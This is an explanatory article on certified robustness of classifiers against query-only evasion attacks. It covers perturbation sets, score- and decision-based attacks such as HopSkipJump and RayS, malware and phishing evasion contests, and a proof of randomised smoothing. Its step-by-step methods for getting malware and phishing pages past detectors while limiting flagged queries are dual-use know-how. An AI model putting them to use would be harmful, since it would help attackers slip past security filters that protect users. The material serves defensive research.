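# Certified robustness of classifiers under query-only evasion attacks

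## What are query-only attacks, plausible inputs and robustness certificates?

Certified robustness is a branch of machine-learning security that aims to prove how a classifier behaves when someone tampers with its inputs. A classifier is a function that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes. For example, it might label a photograph "cat" or "dog", or a file "malicious" or "benign". Most modern classifiers compute a confidence score for every class and return the class with the highest score. If f(x)ᵢ is the score for class i on input x, the predicted label is F(x) = argmaxᵢ f(x)ᵢ. The scores depend on the model's parameters, which are the numbers adjusted during training.

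An evasion attack alters an input at test time so that a trained classifier gives it the wrong label. It leaves the classifier unchanged, unlike poisoning, in which the attacker interferes with the training data or the model. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) dates the earliest known evasion attacks to 1988 and attacks on spam filters to 2004. In 2013 two groups independently showed how to construct such inputs by following the gradient, the direction in which a small change to the input moves the classifier's output fastest. Attackers in the field often use cruder methods. In one case NIST describes, researchers examined 4,600 samples that a commercial phishing detector had marked as uncertain and found 100 evasions. The attackers had cropped, masked or blurred images without running any optimisation.

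### What the attacker knows

A white-box attacker knows the model completely, including its architecture and parameters, and can compute gradients directly. Few real attackers know this much, and researchers study white-box attacks mainly as the worst case. A query-only attacker, usually called a black-box attacker in the literature, can submit inputs and observe outputs but has no access to the parameters. Any customer of a cloud service that sells predictions has this kind of access. Grey-box attackers fall in between. For example, they may know which features a malware detector extracts but not how it weighs them.

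Query-only attacks differ in what the attacker sees after each query. In a score-based attack, the attacker receives the classifier's confidence scores. In a decision-based attack, the attacker receives only the final label, such as "match" or "no match" from a face-recognition tool. If an edit lowers a file's malicious score from 0.98 to 0.95, an attacker who sees the scores learns that the edit helped, but the label stays "malicious" until the file crosses the decision boundary. Search algorithms exist for both types of attack. Many commercial services fall between the two and return scores for only a few of the most likely classes. Suya, Suri and colleagues (2023) surveyed 164 attacks on image classifiers in *SoK* and found only one designed explicitly for this intermediate setting.

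The query budget is the number of inputs the attacker may submit. Suya and colleagues point out that rate limits, the price of each query and the fear of arousing suspicion can all keep it small. It can also be practically unlimited, for example when a vendor ships a model to run on the customer's own machine inside a secure enclave, a protected area of the processor that hides the parameters. In *Query Complexity of Adversarial Attacks*, Głuch and Urbanke (2020) treat black-box and white-box access as two ends of one scale, since an attacker with enough queries learns the function exactly.

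Some attackers cannot query the target at all. A malware author, for example, may have no way to test a file against the detector that a particular victim runs. The author can still try a transfer attack, which involves training or downloading a substitute model, running a white-box attack on it, and sending the result to the real target in the hope that it fails in the same way. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) defines this setting as one in which the attacker sends the target no queries while constructing the input. Transfer attacks succeed often enough to be a serious method, apparently because separately trained models learn overlapping decision boundaries. Attackers who can query the target can also use a substitute to choose a starting point and then refine it with queries. Keeping the target's parameters secret therefore gives less protection than it might seem to.

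### Which changes count

An altered input must still serve the attacker's purpose, a requirement called the plausibility constraint. Without it, a malware author could get the label "benign" by sending the detector a harmless calculator program, which would accomplish nothing. The perturbation set S(x) represents this constraint formally as the set of altered inputs that the threat model allows for an original input x. An attack on an input with true label y succeeds if the attacker finds some x′ in S(x) with F(x′) ≠ y. For this to count as an error, every member of S(x) must still deserve the label y, because otherwise a classifier that changed its answer might be right. *RobustBlack* (2024) includes this condition in its definition.

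For images, researchers usually take S(x) to be a ball around the original:

S(x) = { x′ : ‖x′ − x‖ₚ ≤ ε }.

Here ε is the maximum size of the change and p determines how to measure it. With p = 2, the size is the Euclidean distance across all the pixel values, and with p = ∞, it is the largest change to any single value. A common choice for small colour photographs is p = ∞ and ε = 8/255, which means each colour value, on its scale from 0 to 255, may change by at most 8.

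For programs, the set can instead consist of everything the attacker could build without breaking the program. Gimenez, Sivaprasad and Fritz (2025), in *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design*, start from a list M of transformations that preserve behaviour, such as adding an unused section to the file. They write P ≤ P′ when some sequence of transformations in M turns program P into program P′, so the set is S(P) = { P′ : P ≤ P′ }. This definition has no ε, and the attacker may apply the transformations any number of times, so only the contents of M limit the attacker. For instance, off-the-shelf tools can add sections to a finished binary, but removing a statically imported function requires the source code, which someone who has rented the malware may not have.

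A network flow, the record of one connection between two machines, gives a third kind of set. The record contains numbers such as the destination port, the count of packets in each direction and the delays between them. Li (2026), in *Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection*, sorts these features by who controls them. The sender sets some directly, including the port, the flags and the sizes of the packets they send. Others, such as the overall flow rate, emerge only from sustained behaviour, and the remote machine determines the rest, for example how many bytes it sends back. If C is the set of directly controllable features, the perturbation set is

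S(x) = { x + δ : δᵢ = 0 for every i outside C, and ‖δ‖₂ ≤ R }.

In one standard dataset, C has 14 members. C includes the gaps between the sender's own packets, which the sender schedules, but not an average gap over both directions, which depends partly on the other machine.

### Why distance suits images better than malware

A small ball is a reasonable stand-in for plausibility when a person will look at the result. Gimenez and colleagues give the example of a fraudulent email that displays a bank's logo, which a spam filter may recognise and check against the sender's address. The attacker wants the filter to miss the logo and the reader to trust it. A slight change to the pixels can achieve both, but a large change would spoil the forgery. The ball must also stay small because, if pixel values run from 0 to 1 and ε reaches 0.5, an attacker can turn every image into the same uniform grey,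 and no classifier could recover the original label.

The ball is still only an approximation of the set of plausible inputs. According to US federal prosecutors, in a case that NIST describes, a man wore various wigs to get fake driver's licences past a face-recognition service. A wig changes many pixels by a large amount, yet a photograph of someone in a wig is plausible. A small ball therefore covers tampering that a viewer would not notice but leaves out other changes that a viewer would notice and accept.

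This reasoning fails almost completely for malware, because the victim never looks at the bytes. Gimenez and colleagues observe that a program that steals passwords is about as useful to its author after several megabytes of padding are added. Even a small change can break the program, since altering one byte in the wrong instruction can stop it from running. A limit on distance in bytes therefore excludes many changes the attacker can easily make and allows many that are useless to them.

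*Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space* (Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues, 2019) gives a fuller list of requirements for a realistic change. The attacker must be able to carry out the change. The altered object must keep the behaviour that matters, which in practice means passing a set of tests, because no general procedure can decide whether two programs behave identically. It must also look ordinary to a human analyst and withstand any cleaning before classification, such as image compression or the removal of code that never runs. A defender who models only some of these requirements will overestimate or underestimate what the attacker can do.

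### Files and the vectors computed from them

Images are also convenient because their pixels are already the numbers that the classifier takes as input. Programs and traffic must first be converted into numbers. Pierazzi and colleagues call the set of real objects the problem space and the set of numerical vectors the feature space. A feature mapping φ converts a file z into a vector x = φ(z). For example, DREBIN, a detector for Android malware, records whether an app contains each of a long list of permissions, web addresses and other components.

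The mapping from files to vectors can't always be reversed, because two different files may produce the same vector and many vectors correspond to no file. *FENCE* (Chernikova and Oprea, 2019) illustrates the second point with four features that must add up to 1, as in the vector (0.2, 0.13, 0.33, 0.34). An attack that treats the features as independent numbers might raise the first to 0.5 and the last to 0.4, bringing the total to 1.36, which no real data could produce. Similarly, the minimum packet size in network traffic can't exceed the average.

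Even where a suitable object exists, the attacker has to build it. *Modeling Realistic Adversarial Attacks against Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2021) gives the example of increasing a flow's duration. The attacker can do this in feature space by writing a larger number, but in problem space must rewrite the malware so that it delays its communications. Such edits also tend to change other features. For example, adding a call to a system function may require valid arguments and extra imported code, which alter the feature vector too. Pierazzi and colleagues call the other features affected side-effect features and note that they may raise or lower the score.

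This matters for proofs because most certificates for programs and traffic concern feature vectors. Pierazzi and colleagues prove that an attack on real objects can exist only if a corresponding attack exists in feature space, under constraints that reflect what real objects can do. A proof that covers every vector the attacker's real edits could produce therefore also covers the edits. If the region it covers also includes impossible vectors, the proof remains valid but is harder to obtain, since a single impossible vector that fools the classifier makes it impossible. A region that is too small is more dangerous. If it leaves out the side effects of a real edit, the edited file may evade the classifier even though the theorem is correct.

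### Certificates and the three accuracies

A certificate is a proof that a classifier F makes the same prediction for an input x and for every x′ in a given perturbation set S(x), so that F(x′) = F(x). For example, suppose a toy detector computes the score 2x₁ − x₂ from two features and answers "malicious" whenever the score is above zero. The input (0.6, 0.5) scores 0.7. If the attacker can change each feature by at most ε, the score can fall by at most 2ε + ε = 3ε, so the answer cannot change while ε is below 0.7/3, or about 0.23. This is the input's certified radius, which varies from input to input.

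For neural networks, the same calculation is much larger. The verifier looks for the smallest margin in S(x) between the score of the correct class and the highest score of any other class, and the certificate holds if that margin is positive. Finding the exact minimum is generally infeasible for large networks, so many verifiers compute a lower bound instead. Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026) use one such method in training in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*. It replaces each input value with a range and carries the ranges through the network layer by layer. The ranges widen along the way, so the bound can fall below zero even when no attack exists. Randomised smoothing produces certificates statistically, by taking a vote of the classifier's predictions on randomly altered copies of the input.

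Researchers summarize a model's performance on a test set with several percentages. Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test inputs that the model classifies correctly. True robust accuracy, the figure researchers would like to know, is the share on which the model stays correct for every member of S(x). *RobustBlack* notes that computing it exactly is NP-hard for the usual distance balls, even for single-layer networks, so no known method stays fast as the problem grows. Researchers instead use two figures they can measure. Empirical robust accuracy is the share of inputs still classified correctly after a particular set of attacks, and certified accuracy is the share that the model classifies correctly and for which a certificate exists.

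For one model and one perturbation set, these figures always come in the same order:

certified accuracy ≤ true robust accuracy ≤ empirical robust accuracy ≤ clean accuracy.

The first inequality holds because a correct input with a certificate is robust by definition. The second holds because an attack confined to S(x) cannot succeed if S(x) contains no error. The last holds because attacks can only remove inputs from the correct ones. The following example uses invented numbers for 100 test inputs.

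| Outcome | Inputs |
|---|---|
| The model is wrong before any change | 8 |
| A first attack succeeds | 24 |
| Only a second, stronger attack succeeds | 5 |
| Both attacks fail, but no certificate exists | 8 |
| A certificate exists | 55 |

Clean accuracy is 92%. Empirical robust accuracy is 68% under the first attack alone and 63% when the second is added. Certified accuracy is 55%. True robust accuracy is therefore between 55% and 63%, and the uncertainty comes entirely from the eight inputs in the fourth row. Li, Xie and Li (2020), in *SoK*, a survey of certification methods, stress that a missing certificate does not show that an input is vulnerable, because the verifier may be too loose. The attacks may also have been too weak. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) calls the empirical figure an upper bound because someone may yet discover a better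 attack. This has happened repeatedly, and NIST cites one study that broke 13 published defences with attacks designed for each.

The ordering can fail if the figures refer to different models or different sets. A certificate for changes of 2/255 per pixel does not cover an attack that uses 8/255, but a proof over a larger set does cover any smaller set inside it. If an attacker may move each of Li's 14 controllable features by up to 0.05, the possible results lie within a Euclidean distance of 0.05 × √14, or about 0.19, of the original input, so a certified radius at least that large covers them. Some certificates hold only with a stated probability, typically 99.9%. At that level, the expected number of false certificates among 100 inputs is at most 0.1, so sampling error could reverse the ordering, but rarely.

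The definition of a certificate does not depend on the attacker's knowledge or query budget. A certificate proves that no member of S(x) changes the prediction. Queries, gradients and substitute models are only ways of searching S(x), so the search fails whether the attacker has ten queries, ten million or a full copy of the parameters. Li and colleagues note that work on certification mainly assumes a white-box attacker for this reason, and that its guarantees extend to attacks nobody has yet invented. An ordinary certificate is stronger than a defence against query-only attackers needs to be, since it must rule out even errors that an attacker with a small budget would probably never find. Głuch and Urbanke ask whether a limit on queries could itself support a guarantee where no such certificate is available.

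## How can an attacker evade a classifier using only its answers?

In a query-only attack, the attacker starts with an input that the classifier labels correctly, submits altered versions, and uses each answer to choose the next version. The main algorithms differ in how they use those answers to find a useful direction in which to change the input.

### Estimating a gradient from scores

A score-based attacker first needs a number that measures how close an input is to being misclassified. *Dashed Line Defense* (Fu, Guo and Luo, 2026) uses the margin L, the score of the correct class minus the highest score of any other class. The attack succeeds once L falls below zero.

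A white-box attacker would compute the gradient of L and move against it. A query-only attacker can estimate the same gradient from pairs of queries. The attacker picks a random direction z and a small distance μ, submits x + μz and x − μz, and divides the difference between the two margins by 2μ. The result is the slope of L along z. Averaging over J random directions gives an estimate of the whole gradient:

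g ≈ (1/J) Σⱼ [ (L(x + μzⱼ) − L(x − μzⱼ)) / 2μ ] zⱼ.

Each direction requires two queries, so 50 directions require 100. The attacker then takes one step, moves the result back into the perturbation set if it falls outside, and uses another 100 queries for the next step.

The toy detector from the previous section, with the score 2x₁ − x₂, shows why the average works. At the input (0.6, 0.5) with μ = 0.1, the two queries along the direction (1, 1) return 0.8 and 0.6, so the slope is 1 and the direction contributes (1, 1). The queries along (1, −1) return 1.0 and 0.4, so the slope is 3 and the contribution is (3, −3). The average is (2, −1), which matches the detector's hidden weights. Four queries were enough because the input has only two features and the directions are at right angles.

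A colour photograph of 224 × 224 pixels has 150,528 values, so 50 random directions give only a rough estimate of the gradient. Attackers therefore often search a smaller space. In *You Only Query Once*, Willmott, Sahu and colleagues (2021) optimise a small tile and repeat it across the image. A smaller tile needs fewer queries, but its rigid pattern may fool the classifier less often.

Willmott and colleagues also spread their queries over many different photographs, using each one only once or twice. This produces a universal perturbation, a single pattern that the attacker can add to any image. On classifiers trained on ImageNet, a large public collection of photographs, such patterns caused errors on more than 60–70% of images. Forcing one particular wrong label was harder, and worked on 66% of images with two queries per image and just over 20% with one. A query limit that counts only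 resubmissions of the same image would do little against this method.

### Random search

Other score-based attacks never estimate a gradient. The attacker tries a random change with one query and keeps it only if the margin falls. The best-known version is *Square Attack* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2019).

When the limit is ε per pixel value, the attack first covers the image with vertical stripes one pixel wide, each shifting the colours by +ε or −ε. At each step, it then picks a square at a random position and sets the shift inside it to +ε or −ε, separately for red, green and blue. If the new image has a lower margin, it replaces the old one. The squares shrink on a fixed schedule. With a budget of 10,000 queries, their area halves eight times, four of them within the first 1,000 queries. If the first squares cover 5% of a 224 × 224 image, their sides shrink from about 50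 pixels to about 3.

Two choices make this crude procedure efficient. The attack only tries shifts of the full ε, because successful perturbations tend to shift nearly every value by that much. It also uses stripes and uniform blocks of colour, to which image networks are unusually sensitive. On ImageNet classifiers, Andriushchenko and colleagues needed 1.8 to 3 times fewer queries on average than the best previous attack of this type.

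Their attack also beat some white-box attacks on standard benchmarks, even though it uses much less information about the model. This is because some defences make the classifier's gradients useless without removing its errors, a problem called gradient masking. Gradient masking stalls attacks that follow gradients, but not random search, which doesn't use them. Testing a model with a white-box attack alone can therefore overstate its empirical robust accuracy.

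### Searching with labels alone

Decision-based attackers have no margin to reduce, so they usually start from an input that the classifier already gets wrong and move it closer to the original. *Back in Black* (2021) describes one way to find a starting point, by adding random noise to the original until the label changes. The noisy image is too distorted to be useful, so the rest of the attack reduces the distortion.

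The standard method is *HopSkipJumpAttack* (Chen, Jordan and Wainwright, 2019), which repeats a cycle that begins with a binary search for the decision boundary. The attacker queries the midpoint between the misclassified image and the original. If the midpoint is still misclassified, the boundary lies between it and the original; otherwise, it lies in the other half. Each query halves the interval containing the boundary. If the two images are 10 units apart, locating the boundary to within 0.01 requires shrinking the interval by a factor of 1,000, which takes ten queries because 2¹⁰ = 1,024.

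Next the attacker estimates which way the boundary faces. Around the boundary point x the attacker submits B slightly altered copies, x + δuᵦ, where each uᵦ is a random direction. A copy with the wrong label counts as +1 and a copy with the original label as −1. With φ standing for this value, the estimate is

v = (1/B) Σᵦ φ(x + δuᵦ) uᵦ.

The average points into the misclassified region. Chen and colleagues prove that its expected direction approaches the true gradient as δ shrinks. The method works only next to the boundary, because elsewhere every copy gets the same label and the average carries no information.

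The attacker then steps along v, starting with a large step and halving it until the new point is misclassified. A new binary search between this point and the original image usually finds a boundary point closer to the original than the last one. The attacker repeats the cycle until the change to the image is small enough or the query budget runs out.

Attackers make nearly all their queries in the middle of the cycle. *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs* (Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr, 2023) found that when the Euclidean version of HopSkipJump was run against ResNet-50, a widely used image network, 93% of its queries were single checks of this kind. An older attack, Opt, used more queries per direction. It ran a full binary search along every random direction, so at ten queries per search, 50 directions took 500 queries. Its successor, Sign-OPT, uses one query per direction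 to check only whether the new direction reaches the boundary sooner than the current one. The resulting estimate is noisier but takes a tenth as many queries.

RayS and SurFree do not estimate a gradient. RayS limits the largest change to any pixel value and searches over directions made up of one plus or minus sign per value. The attacker flips all the signs inside a rectangle and makes one query at the current distance. If the classifier returns the original label, the attacker drops the flip. If the label is wrong, the new direction is better, and the attacker uses a binary search to measure by how much. SurFree instead minimises Euclidean distance and uses a geometric approximation of the boundary.

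Maho, Furon and Le Merrer (2022), in *Randomized Smoothing Under Attack*, report that all three attacks work well within 1,000 queries. Binary search is the only tool the attacks share, and they depend on it to different degrees. HopSkipJump needs a point almost exactly on the boundary, or the classifier gives all altered copies of that point the same label. SurFree needs the boundary to be smooth. An inaccurate binary search leaves RayS with a larger change to the input than necessary, but RayS can still continue its search. These differences matter when a classifier's answers are partly random, as a smoothed classifier's are.

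### How many queries the attacks need

The first decision-based method, the Boundary Attack, needed over 100,000 queries to find small changes reliably. Later attacks cut this by a factor of 10 to 1,000. Chen and colleagues note that Google's image-recognition service allowed 1,800 requests a minute in 2019. At that rate, 100,000 queries take about 56 minutes, while 1,752 queries, a number within the later attacks' range, take less than one minute. The rate limit would hardly have hindered the later attacks, though the price of the queries might have.

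Debenedetti and colleagues compared several attacks on ImageNet photographs. The table below gives the median number of queries each attack needed to reduce the median change to a photograph to a given size. The last column counts the queries for which the classifier still returned the label the attacker wanted to avoid.

| Attack | Size of change | All queries | Queries with the original label |
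|---|---|---|---|
| Opt | Euclidean distance 10 | 9,731 | 4,975 (51%) |
| Boundary Attack | Euclidean distance 10 | 4,555 | 3,843 (84%) |
| Sign-OPT | Euclidean distance 10 | 2,873 | 1,528 (53%) |
| HopSkipJump | Euclidean distance 10 | 1,752 | 953 (54%) |
| HopSkipJump | 8/255 per value | 3,591 | 1,789 (50%) |
| RayS | 8/255 per value | 328 | 244 (74%) |

Score-based attacks can need even fewer queries. According to *Random Logit Scaling* (2026), the strongest need only dozens where decision-based attacks need thousands. That comparison holds for favourable cases, but RayS needs only a few hundred queries and no scores, and some score-based attacks use thousands. *Reinforcement Learning Platform for Adversarial Black-box Attacks with Custom Distortion Filters* (2025) reports success on every ImageNet test image within 3,500 queries, while the experiments on competing methods allowed up to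 10,000. *STROKE* (2026), which covers about 1% or 2% of the image instead of changing every pixel slightly, also reaches high success rates within a few thousand queries. Neither result reliably ranks the methods, because both comparisons use some figures that other researchers had published for the rival methods.

*Contract And Conquer* (Chistyakova and Pautov, 2026) gave every attack about 500 queries per image on the same 100 ImageNet photographs. The paper's own method, which shares its title, uses about 300 queries to train a substitute model on images similar to the target. It then runs white-box attacks on the substitute, tries the results on the real classifier and retrains after each failure. The table gives the success rate and, after the comma, the average of the largest change to any pixel value, converted to a scale of 0 to 255. ViT-B is a vision transformer, a newer type of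 network than ResNet-50.

| Attack | Attacker sees | ResNet-50 | ViT-B |
|---|---|---|---|
| HopSkipJump | label | 100%, 92 | 100%, 144 |
| Sign-OPT | label | 100%, 141 | 100%, 181 |
| GeoDA | label | 100%, 46 | 100%, 48 |
| Contract And Conquer | label | 100%, 39 | 100%, 42 |
| Square Attack | scores | 98%, 64 | 26%, 64 |
| Contract And Conquer | scores | 100%, 31 | 100%, 37 |

HopSkipJump's perfect success rates mean little on their own because the attack starts from a misclassified image and counts as successful even if it makes no progress. Its progress is measured by how far the altered image is from the original. After 500 queries, its average largest change was 92, more than eleven times the usual limit of 8, which is consistent with the earlier measurement that it needs about 3,600 queries to get down to 8. Even the smallest distance in the table, 31, is almost four times the limit.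 Square Attack's success rate is more informative because the attack fixes the size of the change in advance. That rate fell from 98% to 26% when the target changed from ResNet-50 to ViT-B. Success rates can therefore be compared only when the query budget, permitted change and target model are given.

### Searching over files that still work

Most of these algorithms rely on the fact that changing an image slightly in any direction, or averaging two images, produces another image. This isn't true of programs or web pages. An attacker can't run a binary search between two programs, for example, because their average is not a program.

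The attacker can instead search over transformations known to preserve function. Let h(z, t) be the file that results from applying such transformations to file z, where t records which ones the attacker used and with what settings. With φ as the mapping from files to feature vectors, the attacker looks for the t that minimises the malicious score

f(φ(h(z, t))).

*Practical Attacks on Machine Learning* (2022), a case study on Windows malware, treats evasion as the same kind of constrained optimisation that researchers use for images, provided the attacker can build a real file for each change. Every candidate is then a working file, so the attacker doesn't need to project it back into a ball of allowed changes. Random search suits this problem well because it needs only a supply of candidates and a way to compare them. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System*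 (2025) models an attacker without gradients who uses random search, generating random neighbours of the current file and continuing from the best one.

An attacker who sees only labels can't measure a file's distance from the decision boundary, but can count the random edits needed to change its label instead. If one version of a file needs five edits before the detector labels it benign and another needs twenty, the first is probably closer to the boundary.

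Restricting the attacker to files that still work removes most of the search space, but it doesn't necessarily help the defender. The attacker may have a few dozen settings to choose instead of 150,528 pixel values, and a single transformation can change many features by a large amount. *Raze to the ground*, a 2023 paper on detectors of phishing web pages, combines fine-grained edits to a page's code that leave its appearance and behaviour intact. A black-box optimiser that chose among these edits needed only 30 queries to ruin the performance of the tested detectors, fewer than almost any attack on images needs.

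When attackers can't be sure that a transformation is safe, they have to test each candidate. Running a program in a sandbox, an isolated environment that records its behaviour, takes time but uses no queries to the detector. The test also determines which results count. CUJO AI's *Machine Learning Security Evasion Competition 2020 Results and Behind the Scenes* (2020) describes how a bug in the last five days of a malware contest made the organisers' system accept files that crashed. The apparent winner lost first place after the organisers noticed.

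### What a flagged query costs

Researchers usually count all queries equally. Debenedetti and colleagues argue that this is wrong for security systems. Someone who uploads harmless holiday photographs to a social network attracts no attention, but someone whose uploads the filter keeps blocking may lose the account. They call a query flagged when the classifier assigns it to the class the attacker wants to evade, and they propose this measure of cost:

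cost = (all queries × c₀) + (flagged queries × c_flagged),

where c₀ is the small cost of any query and c_flagged is the much larger extra cost of a blocked one. Every attack they tested had at least half of its queries flagged. This follows from the way the attacks work. If the boundary is roughly flat near the attacker's point, random copies around it fall on either side about equally often. Existing score-based attacks would do worse, since they typically start from the original, flagged input and stay on that side until they succeed.

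A different search can reduce the number of flagged queries. In the earlier example, where the attacker locates a boundary to within 0.01 on a line of length 10, a binary search uses ten queries, of which about five are flagged. The attacker could instead start at the misclassified end and move towards the original in steps of 0.01. Only the query that crosses the boundary is flagged, but the search may take 1,000 queries. A compromise is to take steps of about 0.32 until the first flag, go back one step, and continue in steps of 0.01. This produces two flagged queries and takes at most about 64 in total. Debenedetti and colleagues took the idea from a textbook puzzle about finding the highest floor from which an egg survives a fall while breaking as few eggs as possible.

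How much this helps depends on the attack. Applied to RayS, it cut flagged queries by a factor of 2.1 to 2.4 at a change of 8/255, but raised total queries by a factor of 2.1 to 3.4. For attacks that minimise Euclidean distance, the best version reduced flagged queries by less than half and multiplied the total by 350 to 1,420. The researchers doubt that anyone could use it profitably against a real system.

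They also ran RayS on 200 images against a commercial filter for sexual content. Real services accept only whole pixel values, which makes the search coarser, and the attack needed a visible change of about 32/255. Ordinary RayS took 225 queries per image, 172 of them flagged, while the modified version took 311, with 79 flagged. Meta's published rules restrict an account for a day after seven violations, so under similar rules the attacker would need about 25 accounts per image with ordinary RayS and 12 with the modified version. These account numbers are a projection, because the filter is sold to developers and its provider does not penalise flagged queries.

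Suya and colleagues say researchers should also count the attacker's computing time. Otherwise, an attack that saves queries by doing heavy calculations between them can look better than it is. They found that some attacks reach notably higher success rates when the comparison includes running time.

### What real attackers do

There is little evidence that criminals use any of these algorithms. Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023), in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, searched a public database of AI incidents and found no case that involved gradient computations. The phishing pages with cropped and blurred images mentioned in the previous section come from the same study. Most of the other pages that had confused that detector were unlike anything in its training data. Apruzzese and colleagues acknowledge that some real attackers may compute gradients, but say they cannot yet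 prove that any do.

Real systems also give an attacker less information than a laboratory model does. Facebook's spam detector, as Apruzzese and colleagues describe it, has four layers, and the first ones are meant to block large-scale attacks, including those that rely on many queries. The final decision combines several layers and arrives with a delay, so a spammer may never learn which message triggered it. Network intrusion detectors are even less accessible. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) points out that they aren't designed for outsiders to query, and considers changes made without any feedback the most practical attack on them.

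The Machine Learning Security Evasion Competition, which CUJO AI ran with partners including Microsoft, falls between laboratory experiments and real crime. Contestants received malicious files and had to get them past several detectors while keeping them working. In 2020 about 60 people registered and five evaded at least one detector, with 5,654 checks in total. Query counts were used only to break ties, in favour of whoever had used the fewest, but the organisers noticed that contestants became slower and more cautious as a result.

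According to CUJO AI's *Announcing the Winners of the 2021 MLSEC* (2021), contestants in the malware competition made almost 90,000 submissions and evaded the best detectors less than 0.2% of the time. Yet the winning team achieved 196 evasions across six detectors with 600 queries, or about three queries per evasion. The low overall rate includes everyone's failures, but a defender has to worry about the most skilled attacker. The winning team did have an advantage that an outsider would lack, because it had also entered its own detector and knew how it worked.

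In a second contest that year, contestants altered ten phishing pages to evade seven detectors, so a perfect score was 70. Each altered page had to look exactly the same as the original in a browser. CUJO AI's *MLSEC 2021 Anti-phishing Evasion Track* (2021) lists four contestants with perfect scores, who used 320, 343, 608 and 9,982 queries. Another contestant used 110,222 queries and scored three. The organisers had needed about 5,000 queries in testing, even with some inside knowledge.

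Query counts were a poor guide to effort here. Apruzzese and colleagues found that, of the leading teams, the one with 608 queries submitted its solution first and the one with 320 submitted last. They conclude that an attacker's time matters more than the number of queries. Both teams relied on their knowledge of web pages and used no optimisation algorithm. A certificate that covers only transformations taken from published attack tools could therefore miss the edits that a skilled person would try first.

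## How does randomised smoothing produce a guarantee?

The searches in the previous section work because a very small change in the right direction can flip a neural network's label. In randomised smoothing, the defender adds heavy random noise to many copies of an input, classifies each copy and returns the most common label. A small deliberate change to the input then shifts the vote only slightly, and the defender can calculate a limit on that shift.

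### The smoothed classifier and its certified radius

Let f be the base classifier, which can be any existing model. The noise η is Gaussian, meaning that the defender draws a separate number for each pixel value from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. The smoothed classifier g returns the label that f is most likely to give to the noisy input:

g(x) = argmax_c P( f(x + η) = c ), where η ~ N(0, σ²I).

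Suppose f gives the label A to noisy copies of x with probability at least p, and p is above one half. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved that g then returns A for every input whose Euclidean distance from x is less than

R = σΦ⁻¹(p).

Here Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below t, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. Since Φ⁻¹(0.5) = 0 and Φ⁻¹(0.977) ≈ 2, a class that wins just over half the vote has a radius near zero, while one that wins 97.7% has a radius of about 2σ. Two other groups had already proved guarantees for the same construction, but with smaller radii.

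The theorem requires no information about the base classifier f apart from p, so f can have any architecture and any number of parameters. This is why researchers applied smoothing to large image models years before they applied other certificates to them.

With pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, an attacker limited to a radius of 1 can change one value by the full 255 steps, 100 values by 25 steps each, or 1,000 values by 8 steps each. Changing every value in a 224 × 224 colour photograph by 8 steps, the usual limit in the previous section, produces a Euclidean distance of about 12.2. The ImageNet certificates described below have radii of 3 or less, so they cover only a small part of the perturbations allowed under that 8-step limit.

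### Why a change inside the radius cannot flip the vote

The noisy copies of x form a cloud of points centred on x. For any change δ of length d, the noisy copies of x + δ form a cloud of the same shape with its centre moved by d. The defender knows that f returns A for at least a share p of the first cloud. The proof must show that f also returns A for more than half of the second.

Cohen and colleagues consider every classifier that satisfies the known condition and look for the one that gives A the smallest share of the second cloud. At each point z, the density of the second cloud divided by that of the first is

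exp( δ·(z − x)/σ² − d²/(2σ²) ).

This ratio depends only on how far z lies from x in the direction of δ, and it rises with that distance. The worst classifier therefore returns A where the ratio is lowest, which is the region H on one side of a flat boundary perpendicular to δ. The boundary is positioned so that H contains exactly a share p of the first cloud.

To see that no other region is worse, let k be the ratio at the boundary of H. Any other region with at least a share p of the first cloud must replace whatever part of that cloud it leaves out of H with at least as much from outside H. The points left out have a ratio of at most k, and the points added have a ratio of at least k, so the exchange cannot lower the region's share of the second cloud. This argument is the Neyman–Pearson lemma, which Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson published in 1933 to find the best test for telling two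 distributions apart.

The rest is a calculation in one dimension. Measured along δ, the first cloud has mean 0 and standard deviation σ, so the boundary of H lies at σΦ⁻¹(p). The second cloud has mean d, so H contains a share of it equal to

Φ( Φ⁻¹(p) − d/σ ).

This share exceeds one half exactly when d < σΦ⁻¹(p), which proves the theorem. If σ = 0.5 and A wins 90% of the original vote, A keeps at least 75% after a change of length 0.3 and at least 53% after a change of length 0.6, and the guarantee ends at a length of 0.64.

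### In what sense the bound is tight

R is the largest radius we can guarantee when p is all we know about f. For any change longer than R, the flat-boundary classifier in the proof has vote share p at x but gives a different answer after the change.

If a classifier's boundary is flat, R equals the exact distance to the nearest error. The toy detector from the first section has the score 2x₁ − x₂, which is 0.7 for the input (0.6, 0.5), so the Euclidean distance to the boundary is 0.7/√5, or 0.313. With σ = 0.25, about 89.5% of noisy copies stay on the malicious side, so R is 0.25 × Φ⁻¹(0.895), which is also 0.313.

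Neural networks have curved boundaries, so the true radius of g can be much larger than R. In *Towards Evading the Limits of Randomized Smoothing*, Ettedgui, Araujo and colleagues (2022) studied this gap for noise drawn evenly from a ball instead of from a Gaussian. They proved that for sharply curved boundaries the gap grows with the number of dimensions, until the standard certificate is worthless even on an easy input. Wherever the standard certificate is exact, a slightly larger ball of noise must lower the vote for the winning class. When they tested trained models on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes, the vote rose on nearly half of the correctly classified images, a sign that the certificate is not exact there.

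Testing f with several kinds of noise would reveal more about its decision boundary and give larger certified radii for the same smoothed classifier. Ettedgui and colleagues prove that this approach can approximate the smoothed classifier's true radius as closely as desired, but in the general case the number of noise distributions required by their proof grows exponentially with the input dimension.

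### Estimating the vote

Nobody can compute p exactly for a neural network, so the defender estimates it by sampling. Cohen and colleagues introduced a four-step procedure for this, and later work largely follows it.

1. Classify a small number of noisy copies, typically 100, and take the most common label as the candidate A.
2. Draw a fresh and much larger set of n noisy copies, often 100,000, and count the k copies that f labels A.
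3. Compute a lower bound p̲ on p that is wrong with probability at most α, usually 0.001.
4. If p̲ is above one half, return A with the radius σΦ⁻¹(p̲). Otherwise abstain.

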